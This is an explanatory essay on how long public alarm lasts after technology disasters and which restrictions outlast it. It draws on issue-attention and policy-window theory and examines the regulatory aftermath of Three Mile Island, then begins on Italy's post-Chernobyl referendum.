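# How long public alarm lasts after a technology disaster, and which restrictions outlast it

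## How public attention to a problem rises and fades

When a reactor melts down, an airliner crashes or a tanker runs aground, news coverage and public worry usually climb within days, stay high for some weeks or months, and then fall, often with the underlying problem still there. Governments tend to act during that period by halting construction, grounding aircraft, opening inquiries and passing laws. Some of these measures are gone within a few years while others stay in force for decades, and it is hard to predict which will last. The United States still regulates oil tankers under an act that Congress passed in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

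Political scientists have studied parts of this question since the early 1970s. Most of their theory comes from the United States, and much of it covers domestic problems in general, so it needs some adjustment to apply to accidents.

### Downs's cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of this rise and fall in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that Americans rarely focus on one domestic issue for long, even an important one, and that changes in their attention are a poor indicator of whether the problem is getting better or worse. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages, which vary in length but "almost always" come in the same order.

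In the first stage, the pre-problem stage, something is badly wrong but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse then than once the public took an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic series of events (his example is the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967) suddenly makes people aware of the problem. They are frightened but also confident that it can be solved, because the public presses politicians to claim that they can solve it quickly and without rearranging society.

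In the third stage, people gradually learn how much money a real solution would take and what large groups would have to give up. They also learn that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions. Cars cause congestion and smog, for example, but people keep buying them to get where they want to go. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people lose heart, others find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage, and its novelty draws attention. The last stage, the post-problem stage, is a long period in which interest occasionally revives but the problem is never the centre of attention.

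Downs did not think every problem went through this. Those that do, he wrote, generally meet three conditions to some degree:

- Only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15 per cent of the population.
- The suffering comes from arrangements that give significant benefits to a majority, or to a powerful minority.
- The problem has nothing intrinsically exciting about it, or no longer does. The riots held attention while they were on television every night, and interest in their causes fell sharply once they stopped.

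Accidents fit these conditions fairly well, although he was not writing about them. Few people live beside a reactor or on an oiled coast, nearly everyone uses the electricity and the fuel, and the dramatic pictures run out. Little euphoria is evident after a meltdown, but the belief that somebody can fix things quickly is common enough.

While public attention is high, Downs wrote, governments may create new institutions, programmes and policies, which "almost always persist" and often have some effect after attention declines. An issue that has been through the cycle therefore keeps a higher average level of attention and effort than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was set up early in the War on Poverty and was still running in 1972, though with far less money than its job required. The office is now weaker evidence of persistence,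 because Congress replaced it with another agency in the mid-1970s and abolished that agency in 1981. However, Head Start, the preschool programme that began under the office, outlived both.

### Peters and Hogwood's test

Downs had little data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that he based the cycle on his own impression of the environmental issue. To gather data, they listed every organisational change in the official manual of the US government from 4 March 1933 to 1 July 1982, a total of 2,071 events. They coded each one as an initiation (a new body), a succession (a body that replaces an older one) or a termination, and sorted the events by policy area and decade. They preferred organisations to budgets as a sign of political interest because founding or closing an agency takes a decision, while a budget can grow just from more people qualifying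 for a benefit.

Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. The peak decade accounted for 67 per cent of all activity in environmental policy, but only 29 per cent in natural resources. Activity declined after the peak decade but was still, on average, 66 per cent higher than before it. Peters and Hogwood took this as support for Downs's point about the aftermath.

The 66 per cent figure is unreliable. Areas that peaked in the 1930s have no earlier period in the data to compare with, and areas that peaked in the 1970s have no later one, so the figure can cover only five areas: defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation. Education, however, peaks in the 1970s in the article's table of total activity, and housing, which peaks in the 1940s, is missing from the list. The decades also differ in length, since the "1930s" run for just under seven years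 and the "1970s" for twelve and a half. Calculated per year, the published counts for transportation fall after its peak, from about 2.2 changes to 1.8, and those for housing fall from about 2.3 to 1.5. Welfare does double, from 1 a year to 2. Defence more than doubles, but that compares the peacetime 1930s with the Cold War. The direction of the finding is still plausible for some areas.

Peters and Hogwood also compared their peaks with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Of the twelve policy areas people mentioned, seven had their peak of organisational activity in the same decade as their peak of public concern. Four had it in the following decade, and one, social welfare, had it in the decade before. This is roughly what one would expect if governments respond to alarm, but decades are a very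 coarse unit for measuring how quickly they respond. If concern peaked in 1969 and Congress founded an agency in 1970, the two count as a decade apart, while concern in 1961 and an agency in 1969 count as simultaneous. For a disaster that fills the news for two months, the study cannot show whether the institution was created during the alarm or well after it.

Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that organisations are also a proxy. A government can move an office from one department to another without changing its policy, and the Army Corps of Engineers changed its whole approach to the environment with hardly any change of structure. An agency that persists may also be doing something different from what its founders intended. In commerce, successions made up 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s, so much of the change after the founding wave replaced organisations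 the government had only just created.

Peters and Hogwood's most useful point may be their objection that Downs never made clear whether people notice the costs before or after the government acts. They observed that the costs often appear only once a law has passed and officials are trying to carry it out. If people notice the costs first, they lose interest and the government may never pass a law. But if a law passes even a few months before then, the early enthusiasm has already produced programmes and agencies, which "will not automatically self-destruct when costs become apparent or interest declines".

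### Focusing events and policy windows

Two later ideas deal with those months more directly. Both come from John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and published the results in 1984. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally the three come together and open a policy window, a period when a proposal has an unusually good chance. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. Attention often shifts to another problem before there is time to develop a new solution, so the people who succeed tend to be those who already had one ready.

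The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon, says a policy window can close because the crisis passes, key personnel change, no alternative emerges, or people believe somebody has already fixed the problem. A quick temporary measure may be enough to create that belief, and so close the window before a lasting rule is adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) mentions in passing that a window can also close before a workable solution has enough evidence behind it.

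A disaster can open a policy window. Kingdon called such a trigger a focusing event, but he used the term loosely enough to include powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition at length. Under that definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same moment as the public, which gives officials and industry little time to prepare their account of what went wrong.

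Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw or what effects it will have. The qualifier is worth keeping because if only disasters that changed policy counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events change policy would be true by definition.

Many disasters never become focusing events. Slow disasters are the clearest example. DeLeo and colleagues argued that COVID-19, despite its effect on Congress and the press, did not meet the definition of a focusing event, because experts had long expected a pandemic, the harm was not confined to one place, and it built up over months. Scattered harm is also less likely to produce a focusing event. Car crashes kill more people than air crashes, but only a few at a time, so they rarely become focusing events the way air crashes do.

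People may also dismiss a single disaster as a fluke. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that experience has to accumulate first. Kingdon had noticed a similar pattern in his interviews. Every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within about eight months of each other.

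Some events seize attention but change little because the two sides already held firm positions. School shootings in the United States are the standard example. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, recalled that after the Columbine shooting of 1999 people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and poorly funded schools. Congress passed the measures that were easiest to legislate, which were harsher penalties and money for school security. Neither the size of a disaster nor the amount of coverage determines whether a law follows or what kind of law it is.

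The same paper connects Kingdon's window to Downs's stages. Birkland argued that after a disaster, those who want change hurry to attach their proposal to the event while the window is open. He argued that their opponents have good reason to delay, because delay moves the debate from alarmed discovery to the stage where people count the costs. Birkland offered this as theory and did not measure how often delay works. If he is right, the date of a law might matter as well as its content, and evidence on the timing of votes after disasters bears directly on that possibility.

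### Where Downs falls short

One criticism of Downs is that his stages come in a fixed order. Birkland made this criticism of stage models of policymaking in general in his 2005 lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, noting that some steps never happen, some happen out of order, and the process does not always finish. Downs did allow for exceptions and for stages of different lengths, but he gave no durations. The environmental writer Donella Meadows described the press going through two full cycles on the environment, with the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 lasting almost a decade. Very little evidence could contradict a model that allows a peak to last anywhere from ten weeks to ten years.

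The neglect of organised groups seems more serious. Downs's explanation relies almost entirely on the moods of the general public. He treats lobbies mainly as beneficiaries of existing arrangements, and hardly at all as groups that might speed up or delay a bill. Yet once an agency exists, its staff want to keep their jobs and its clients would lose something if it closed. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that the clients often have a legal right to be consulted. Staff and clients stay active after the public loses interest, which is probably a large part of why institutions persist. Downs noticed this persistence but did not really explain it.

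Some issues do not fade. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013), a post on a course blog, contrasts Downs with the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone, who argue that attention to a health danger can build step by step until the government intervenes extensively, as happened with tobacco. The steps include social disapproval, research that establishes the danger, the demonising of users and of the industry, and finally a mass movement. The post raises the fair question of whether the mass movement might only be the start of a Downs cycle. The economy also stays near the top of the polls decade after decade, but it affects nearly everybody, so it does not meet Downs's first condition and he would not have expected it to fade.

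Disasters may also not fit Downs's pattern. Peters and Hogwood suspected that attention to crises such as wars and energy shortages follows a different course, because the event continues or stops whatever the public thinks about it. Nobody expected people to tire of the Second World War and stop paying attention to it, for example. A damaged reactor that leaks for months falls somewhere between a war and the social problems Downs described.

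### Attention, attitude and behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether alarm lasts partly because some measure attention, some measure attitudes and some measure behaviour. Attention is how much people and the media think and talk about an issue, whatever their view of it. Researchers measure it by counting news stories or by using polls that ask people to name the country's most important problem. Attitude is whether people favour or oppose something when a pollster asks them directly. Behaviour is what people do, such as cancelling a flight or moving away from a power station.

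People can stop naming an issue as one of the biggest problems and still support action on it, so polls that ask only about the biggest problems can make it look as if the public has stopped caring. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of American polling and found that pollution had largely disappeared from answers about the biggest problems, while support for protecting the environment had held up.

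Gun control shows how little public support can achieve without attention. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, puts support for universal background checks at over 90 per cent, but no federal law requires them. Support for stricter laws can rise by up to 20 per cent after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, and the legislative process takes much longer.

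Behaviour may reflect price and convenience more than fear. A traveller who is still uneasy about an aircraft may board it because it is the only flight that day. Measured rates of decline differ between news coverage, polls and behaviour, so "the alarm faded after three months" means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

### The claim under test

Downs, Kingdon and Birkland all point towards the same hypothesis about timing, though none of them states it in quite this form. Put so that it could turn out false, it reads: *a restriction adopted after a technology disaster outlasts the alarm only if somebody institutionalises it before attention fades.*

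Institutionalising a restriction means building it into a statute, a binding rule, an agency, a court order or a standing organisation, so that undoing it takes a deliberate act. A minister's promise or a company's voluntary pause does not qualify. Attention has faded when coverage or public concern has fallen most of the way back to its level before the accident. A restriction outlasts the alarm if it still binds long afterwards, and ten years is a reasonable threshold where enough time has passed.

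Half of the claim is close to a truism, because anything that takes a deliberate act to undo tends to last longer than something that lapses by itself. The half about timing could more easily be wrong. The clearest evidence against it would be a binding restriction that a government first adopted after attention had gone, with no new accident to revive it, and that then lasted. A few such cases would weaken the claim. If they were common, the advice to hurry would be wrong, and a government might do better to wait for the investigators. Peters and Hogwood found four policy areas in which organisational activity peaked a decade after public concern. This suggests that such cases exist, but the units are too coarse to settle the matter.

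Informal restrictions that lasted would also count against the claim that institutions make restrictions last. Suppose companies gave up a practice after an accident and never resumed it, even though no law or standing body held them to that decision. A changed attitude or commercial caution would then explain why the restriction lasted. Cost has to be ruled out in such cases, because an industry that was already losing money may stop building for reasons unrelated to the accident, which would look like a lasting restriction from outside.

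A law passed at the height of the alarm and repealed five years later is evidence against Downs's stronger statement that what governments create at the peak almost always persists. It does not refute the "only if" claim, which makes early action necessary but not sufficient. If many early laws were repealed so soon, timing would still matter, but less than how hard a law is to repeal and who would fight to keep it.

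## Three Mile Island and the American nuclear reforms

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, although the control room's instruments indicated it had closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors, describes what followed in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, thought the system was filling up, and cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated and about half of it melted, but engineers found no strong evidence of melting until 1985.

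*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) recounts five days in which officials argued over whether to evacuate the area while not knowing the state of the core. Walker was the NRC's historian, and he judges its officials less harshly than most of the investigators did. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children near the plant to leave, and lifted the advice on 9 April. The two million or so people in the region received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no measurable effect on cancer rates, though a team from the University of North Carolina disputed this in 1997. The accident was important because it made people imagine a larger disaster. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown in California that had opened twelve days earlier, helped them imagine it.

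### Opinion in the first ten months

Pollsters ran more than forty surveys on the accident and nuclear power between April 1979 and January 1980. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed them and relied most on two long-running series. In one, Harris pollsters repeatedly asked whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear power plants in the United States.

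| Harris poll | Lead of supporters over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

By August supporters had regained 18 of the 25 points they had lost. Their lead shrank again, without a new accident, after the commission investigating Three Mile Island published its findings on 31 October. President Carter had appointed the commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The lead then recovered again, but in January it was still less than half its size before the accident.

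The low point is less certain than the table makes it look. Walker gives a ten-point lead, 52 to 42, in a Harris poll for 4 and 5 April, so the one-point lead probably comes from a slightly later survey.

Most of the rise in opposition to local nuclear plants seems to have come before the accident. A *New York Times*–CBS poll found on 5 April 1979 that 56 per cent of Americans would disapprove of a nuclear plant in their own community, up from 33 per cent in July 1977. Harris had already found 56 per cent opposed to a local plant in October 1978, five months before the accident, though the pollsters and the exact questions differed. Views on safety changed little after the accident. In October 1978, 64 per cent called nuclear plants "very safe" or "somewhat safe", and a week after the accident 67 per cent did, though fewer chose "very safe".

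Opposition to new plants varied by 40 percentage points across twelve survey questions that linked the plants to a statement about safety, depending on how much reassurance the question contained. Between 67 and 75 per cent of respondents approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were answered, which was almost exactly the proposal before Congress. Only 15 to 20 per cent wanted to close every plant permanently.

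### Opposition grew after the news had moved on

After an initial recovery, support for nuclear power fell even as attention to the accident faded. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* summarised the sociologist Eugene Rosa's analysis of 26 years of answers, starting in 1975, to the question about building new plants. Support was strong until the late 1970s, and opinion was fairly evenly divided after the accident. Opposition then grew strongly in the early 1980s, and support reached its low in 1988.

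Rosa linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and thought the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had little effect. Weapons are a plausible cause, since large disarmament marches took place in the early 1980s and people do not entirely separate nuclear weapons from nuclear power. But the evidence is a correlation, and the end of the period does not fit the explanation well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, yet support for new reactors was at its lowest the following year.

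Another possible cause is the accident itself, which kept producing bad news for years. In March 1980 about five hundred people packed a fire hall in Middletown, the town nearest the plant, to shout at NRC staff who wanted to vent radioactive krypton from the damaged building. In 1981 the NRC reported that two shift supervisors at the undamaged Unit 1 had cheated in their licensing examinations. The operating company, Metropolitan Edison, was convicted on criminal charges over falsified leak tests at Unit 2. Local feeling hardened, with surveys finding that approval of how the government had managed the accident fell among nearby residents from 69 per cent in April 1979 to 32 per cent in March 1980. It is less clear whether people in distant states such as Texas or Oregon followed any of this.

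Another explanation is that people stopped believing they needed the electricity. Resources concluded in 1980 that many Americans tolerated nuclear power because they thought the country could not do without it. In 2019, Gallup similarly linked the rise and fall of support since the 1990s to energy prices. It found that 62 per cent favoured nuclear power in 2010, when oil was expensive, and 44 per cent in 2016, when it was cheap. This explanation fits the later decades well, as it does the mid-1980s, when oil prices collapsed. It fits less well for 1980 and 1981, when oil was very expensive and opposition was already growing. None of the three explanations accounts for the whole curve, and they probably overlapped.

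Whatever the cause, public opposition to nuclear power grew as news coverage of Three Mile Island declined. Anyone judging by headlines alone would have concluded by 1983 that Americans had got over the accident.

### The moratorium in Congress

A halt to new construction permits drew more votes and lobbying in 1979 than any other restriction. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it in the House of Representatives and attached it to the bill authorising the NRC's spending for the coming year. In May the House Interior Committee approved a six-month halt by 23 votes to 7, over its chairman's objections. It also voted to stop new reactors from operating until the federal government had approved an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, expected the House to agree and told reporters, "I would be very surprised if it didn't pass," according to The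 Press' *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants* (1979).

On 17 July the Senate rejected a similar amendment from Gary Hart and Edward Kennedy by 34 votes to 57. The Carter administration opposed the amendment, according to *Nuclear Power*, part of the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard on members of Congress. The House rejected Markey's amendment by 135 to 254 on 29 November.

Downs's issue-attention cycle explains the July vote fairly well but the November vote badly. In July, supporters' lead over opponents of new plants was growing again, drivers were queuing for petrol, and a halt to any source of energy had begun to look expensive. But the Kemeny Commission published a harsh report shortly before the November vote, and Harris polls twice found opponents of new plants ahead that autumn. If fading alarm had been the main obstacle, Markey should have done better in November than in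 July.

By then, however, the NRC had stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences on its own authority while it studied the accident. LCV's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* called the House vote partly symbolic for this reason, and estimated that it could have affected six to eight plants. Members who wanted a pause already had one, and could vote against Markey's amendment without defending continued licensing. The Kemeny Commission had also considered recommending a moratorium on construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority of its members, which gave the amendment's opponents some political cover. In Kingdon's terms, the NRC's temporary pause had probably helped to close the policy window.

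President Carter endorsed the NRC's licensing pause in December 1979 and urged the agency to end it within six months. The NRC allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, and in August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident. It licensed dozens more reactors over the following decade.

Markey's moratorium would also have expired. He named six reactors in Oregon, Massachusetts, Arizona and Texas that it would delay by six months. Utilities cancelled all six within a few years, much more for financial reasons than because of Congress.

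### The rules that passed

While Congress argued about permits, the NRC was rewriting the requirements for existing reactors. An internal task force under Roger Mattson produced its first recommendations in less than three months and described them as "narrow, specific, and urgent". It called for instruments that directly showed how much coolant was in the core and whether the relief valve was open, neither of which the operators had known. The NRC also installed direct telephone lines to every plant, because communications during the accident had been very poor, and expanded a programme begun in 1977 that stationed its inspectors permanently on site.

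The NRC's fuller response was the TMI Action Plan, published in May 1980. Its tasks included operator training, control-room design, siting, emergency preparedness and changes to the agency's own management. The plan was not binding by itself. In November 1980 the NRC issued NUREG-0737, which set out what each plant had to do, such as putting an engineer on every shift to advise the operators and testing relief valves. The NRC enforced these requirements through orders and licence conditions.

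Emergency planning was more contentious. In July 1979 the NRC opened an expedited rule-making, the formal process in which an agency proposes a binding rule, takes comments and adopts it. The NRC issued the final rule in August 1980. It required plans for a zone extending about ten miles from each plant, where people might inhale radioactive material or be directly exposed to radiation, and a zone extending about fifty miles, where food might become contaminated. A new plant could not get an operating licence without a satisfactory plan.

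The industry and many members of Congress immediately saw that a state or county that opposed a reactor could refuse to plan for an emergency there. This happened in 1983, when Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham reactor on Long Island and refused to take part in planning. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that a utility's own plan might be enough, but Shoreham's owner gave up two years later, and the reactor closed without ever entering commercial service. A procedural rule about evacuation had helped stop a finished reactor permanently, a more lasting effect than the half-year delay the moratorium would have imposed on some unbuilt ones.

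Congress eventually passed the NRC's authorisation bill, and Carter signed it on 30 June 1980. The act dropped the moratorium but kept a softened version of the Interior Committee's other proposal. It made new operating licences depend on an acceptable emergency plan, and let the NRC accept a utility's plan where the state or local one was missing or inadequate. It also raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. After the accident, the NRC had cited Metropolitan Edison for 148 violations and calculated penalties of $725,000, but the old limits held the fine to $155,000.

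Within two weeks of the accident the chief executives of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee, and in January 1980 the industry's own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), began work with a budget of $11 million from its members. INPO inspects plants, rates them against its own standards and shows the executives how their plants compare. Walker quotes a scholar who called the method "management by embarrassment". After the NRC found in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were routinely asleep on duty, INPO went further and pressed the utility's board until it replaced the company's senior managers.

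The utility executives who founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said openly that a bad accident at one plant could ruin them all, and that they wanted to keep the government from prescribing how they ran their companies. No statute created INPO, yet it is still operating more than four decades later. Its members have reason to keep paying for it whether or not the public is thinking about reactors.

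### Why these measures succeeded

The Atomic Energy Act already gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) power to set safety requirements, so it could act without a House majority while the moratorium, which needed one, was going through committees.

Mattson's task force, the Kemeny Commission and a $3 million inquiry that the NRC commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin also agreed that the main failures were human: poor training, bad management and confusing control rooms. They therefore recommended much the same remedies, and the industry accepted most of them. Their agreement did not help when a proposal threatened existing arrangements. Kemeny and Rogovin both wanted to replace the five-member NRC with a single administrator, but Carter's advisers found no support for this among key members of Congress, and he settled for giving the chairman more power.

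Cost probably mattered as well. Walker writes that the reforms added significantly to the cost of plants under construction and in operation. But each utility paid its share gradually, whereas a moratorium would have been a single, conspicuous decision to hold back energy during an energy crisis. Utilities also recovered some of the money as their reactors ran more of the time. American reactors produced power 50 to 60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and about 70 per cent a decade later, an improvement Walker credits partly to the reforms.

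The dates fit poorly with the claim that, to last, a restriction must become an institution before attention fades. INPO was founded nine months after the accident, and the Action Plan followed at fourteen months, the authorisation act at fifteen and the emergency-planning rule at seventeen. By August 1980 the accident was no longer news outside Pennsylvania, although the Kemeny and Rogovin reports had revived interest during the winter. The emergency-planning rule therefore counts against a strict reading of the claim, because the NRC adopted it late and it has lasted. The rule is consistent with a looser reading, in which only the decision to begin had to come early in this case. The NRC started the rule-making less than four months after the accident, and an agency that has opened a formal proceeding tends to finish it even without public excitement.

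The longest halt applied to a single reactor. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut. Its owner expected a quick restart, but the cheating scandal delayed it, and in 1982 a group called People Against Nuclear Energy persuaded an appeals court that the NRC had to consider the psychological stress a restart would cause. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1983. The NRC finally approved the restart by four votes to one in May 1985, and Unit 1 returned to service that October after more than six years. About fifty people protested. The order had kept the plant closed long after the large protests ended, because lifting it required winning the case before the NRC and several courts.

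### Did the accident end American reactor building?

New reactor orders disappeared after Three Mile Island, but utilities went on completing plants they had already started through the 1980s and into the 1990s. This contradicts Gallup's 2019 statement that the accident "effectively halted the expansion of nuclear power", with no new plants constructed for thirty years. It also contradicts the common view that the real restriction was a halt in construction, rather than any of these measures. The question is whether the accident caused the loss of new orders.

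Hultman and Koomey object in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They make their case at greater length in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an essay written after the Fukushima disaster. The last reactor order before the long gap came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

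According to the essay, most of this had economic causes. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth dropped to around 3 per cent. Utilities normally aim for capacity 15 to 20 per cent above peak demand, but they had 27 per cent more in 1974 and between 30 and 41 per cent more in every year from 1975 to 1984. Interest rates peaked at about 20 per cent just after the accident, a ruinous rate for a project that must borrow for a decade before it earns anything. Builders had also begun some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. France, Germany and Britain had delays and rising costs too, without any comparable accident.

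I find most of this convincing as an account of why the orders stopped, but the 40 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that the industry was already in trouble, but not what would have happened to the other 60 per cent without the accident, since a utility might have cancelled a half-built plant in 1982 because of weak demand, new safety rules, or both. Koomey and Hultman concede that the rules raised costs and delayed some plants under construction, and that the accident did lasting damage to the industry's credibility. They also say that we will probably never know exactly how much each cause contributed. They suggest a useful test, which is to compare construction times with the growth of demand in each state. If construction slowed equally after 1979 in states where demand was still rising, the accident would deserve more of the blame.

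Cost explains much of the gap in reactor orders, so the gap is weak evidence that an informal restriction can last for decades without a law.

### The reforms since 1998

The formal rules survived the 1980s largely intact. The first serious challenge came in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the NRC's budget, threatened to cut it by about a third. He thought the agency was imposing too many pointless requirements on well-run plants. The cut never happened, but the NRC changed how it oversaw plants. Since 1980 it had periodically graded each plant under a system that utilities disliked as subjective. In 2000 it replaced the grades with the Reactor Oversight Process, under which it relies on numerical indicators and a standard set of inspections, and sends more inspectors only where a plant shows signs of trouble. In 1999 the NRC also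 disbanded an office it had created after the accident to look for warning signs in data from operating plants, and moved the work elsewhere.

The reforms of 1980 survived, and plants still had to train operators on simulators and rehearse evacuations. But the episode showed that an agency can loosen its supervision considerably without repealing many rules, and that a senator with power over its budget can bring this about when few people are paying attention.

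A broader revision is now under way. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. The first major change to the reactor rules under the order became final in October 2026. It lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have authorised, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements. Even this fairly narrow rule took more than six months from proposal to adoption and drew 136 sets of comments.

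Larger changes were still only proposals in the autumn. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page licensing proposal in July. In September the NRC proposed another package, summarised in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). It would allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, reduce routine record-keeping, revise the reporting of non-emergency events, and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. The agency became stricter on several of these subjects after 1979. The NRC says the changes would keep strong safety margins and remove requirements that experience has made unnecessary. Some of the old rules probably are unnecessary, but identifying them would require reviewing each one.

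The 1980 Action Plan included a task to strengthen the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that reviews reactor designs. In an unusually direct reversal, the NRC announced a rule in November 2026 that narrows the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. Sparing experts from reviewing familiar designs may well make sense, though the NRC regarded Unit 2 as a familiar design in the late 1970s.

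Unit 1's owner, now called Constellation, closed the reactor in 2019, forty years after the accident at neighbouring Unit 2, because its electricity cost too much. Constellation has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. It has a $1 billion federal loan, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for its data centres. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that in September the NRC found the restart would have no significant environmental impact. Constellation was still seeking an exemption and three licence amendments to run the reactor until April 2034, and has talked of running it until 2054.

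Crane is one of three closed American plants that their owners are trying to revive, with as much as $4.4 billion in federal loans. According to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after decommissioning had begun. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the agency that the owners were not spending enough to make the restarts safe. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) reports that some of Crane's neighbours were also uneasy at a public meeting in July. But Unit 1 closed because of low electricity prices and is reopening because a customer is willing to pay more, roughly as Hultman and Koomey would have predicted.

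## Chernobyl and Italy's 1987 nuclear referendum

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and over the following days the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. Italians were advised not to drink fresh milk or eat leafy vegetables. Although no Italian reactor had failed and none was of the Chernobyl type, within little more than four years Italy had closed all its nuclear power stations, and it has generated no nuclear electricity since. The United States, by contrast, kept its reactors running after an accident on its own soil.

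### A programme that was mostly on paper

In March 1986, a month before the accident, the Italian parliament adopted an energy plan that called for more nuclear capacity, according to *Nuclear Power in Italy* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The reversal that followed was less abrupt than it looks, because Italy had been adopting ambitious nuclear plans for twenty years and building very little.

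Italy's central bank reviewed this history in its evidence to parliament, *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (Banca d'Italia, 2026). In the mid-1960s Italy was the world's third-largest producer of nuclear power, with three stations that had opened within about a year of each other. The new state electricity company, ENEL, then took them over and slowed the construction of new ones. It planned 3,000 megawatts of new capacity for 1966 to 1971 but began only one station, Caorso, of about 860 megawatts. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government announced twenty more stations within ten years, without naming the sites or the type of reactor. One estimate put the cost at over €7 billion a year in 2010 money. The state was providing less than €1.5 billion a year, which also had to cover ENEL's losses from the oil crisis.

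Many towns did not want a reactor. ENEL had to move two units planned for Molise, in the south, to Lombardy and Piedmont, where the local governments objected just as strongly. Caorso, the last Italian reactor to start up, produced its first power in 1978. In 1983 parliament tried to overcome the resistance with a law that let a committee of ministers, the CIPE, choose sites. The law also required ENEL to pay the towns that accepted them.

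In 1986 nuclear power supplied 4.6 per cent of Italy's electricity, compared with 69.7 per cent in France, 25.3 per cent in Germany and 18.4 per cent in Britain. Italians could give it up without noticing much difference at home, at least in the short run.

### From the accident to the ballot

Article 75 of the Italian constitution lets 500,000 voters demand an abrogative referendum, which can repeal a law or part of one. Voters can only delete words from existing laws, so they cannot write a ban. The result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. Excluded subjects include taxes, budgets and the ratification of treaties.

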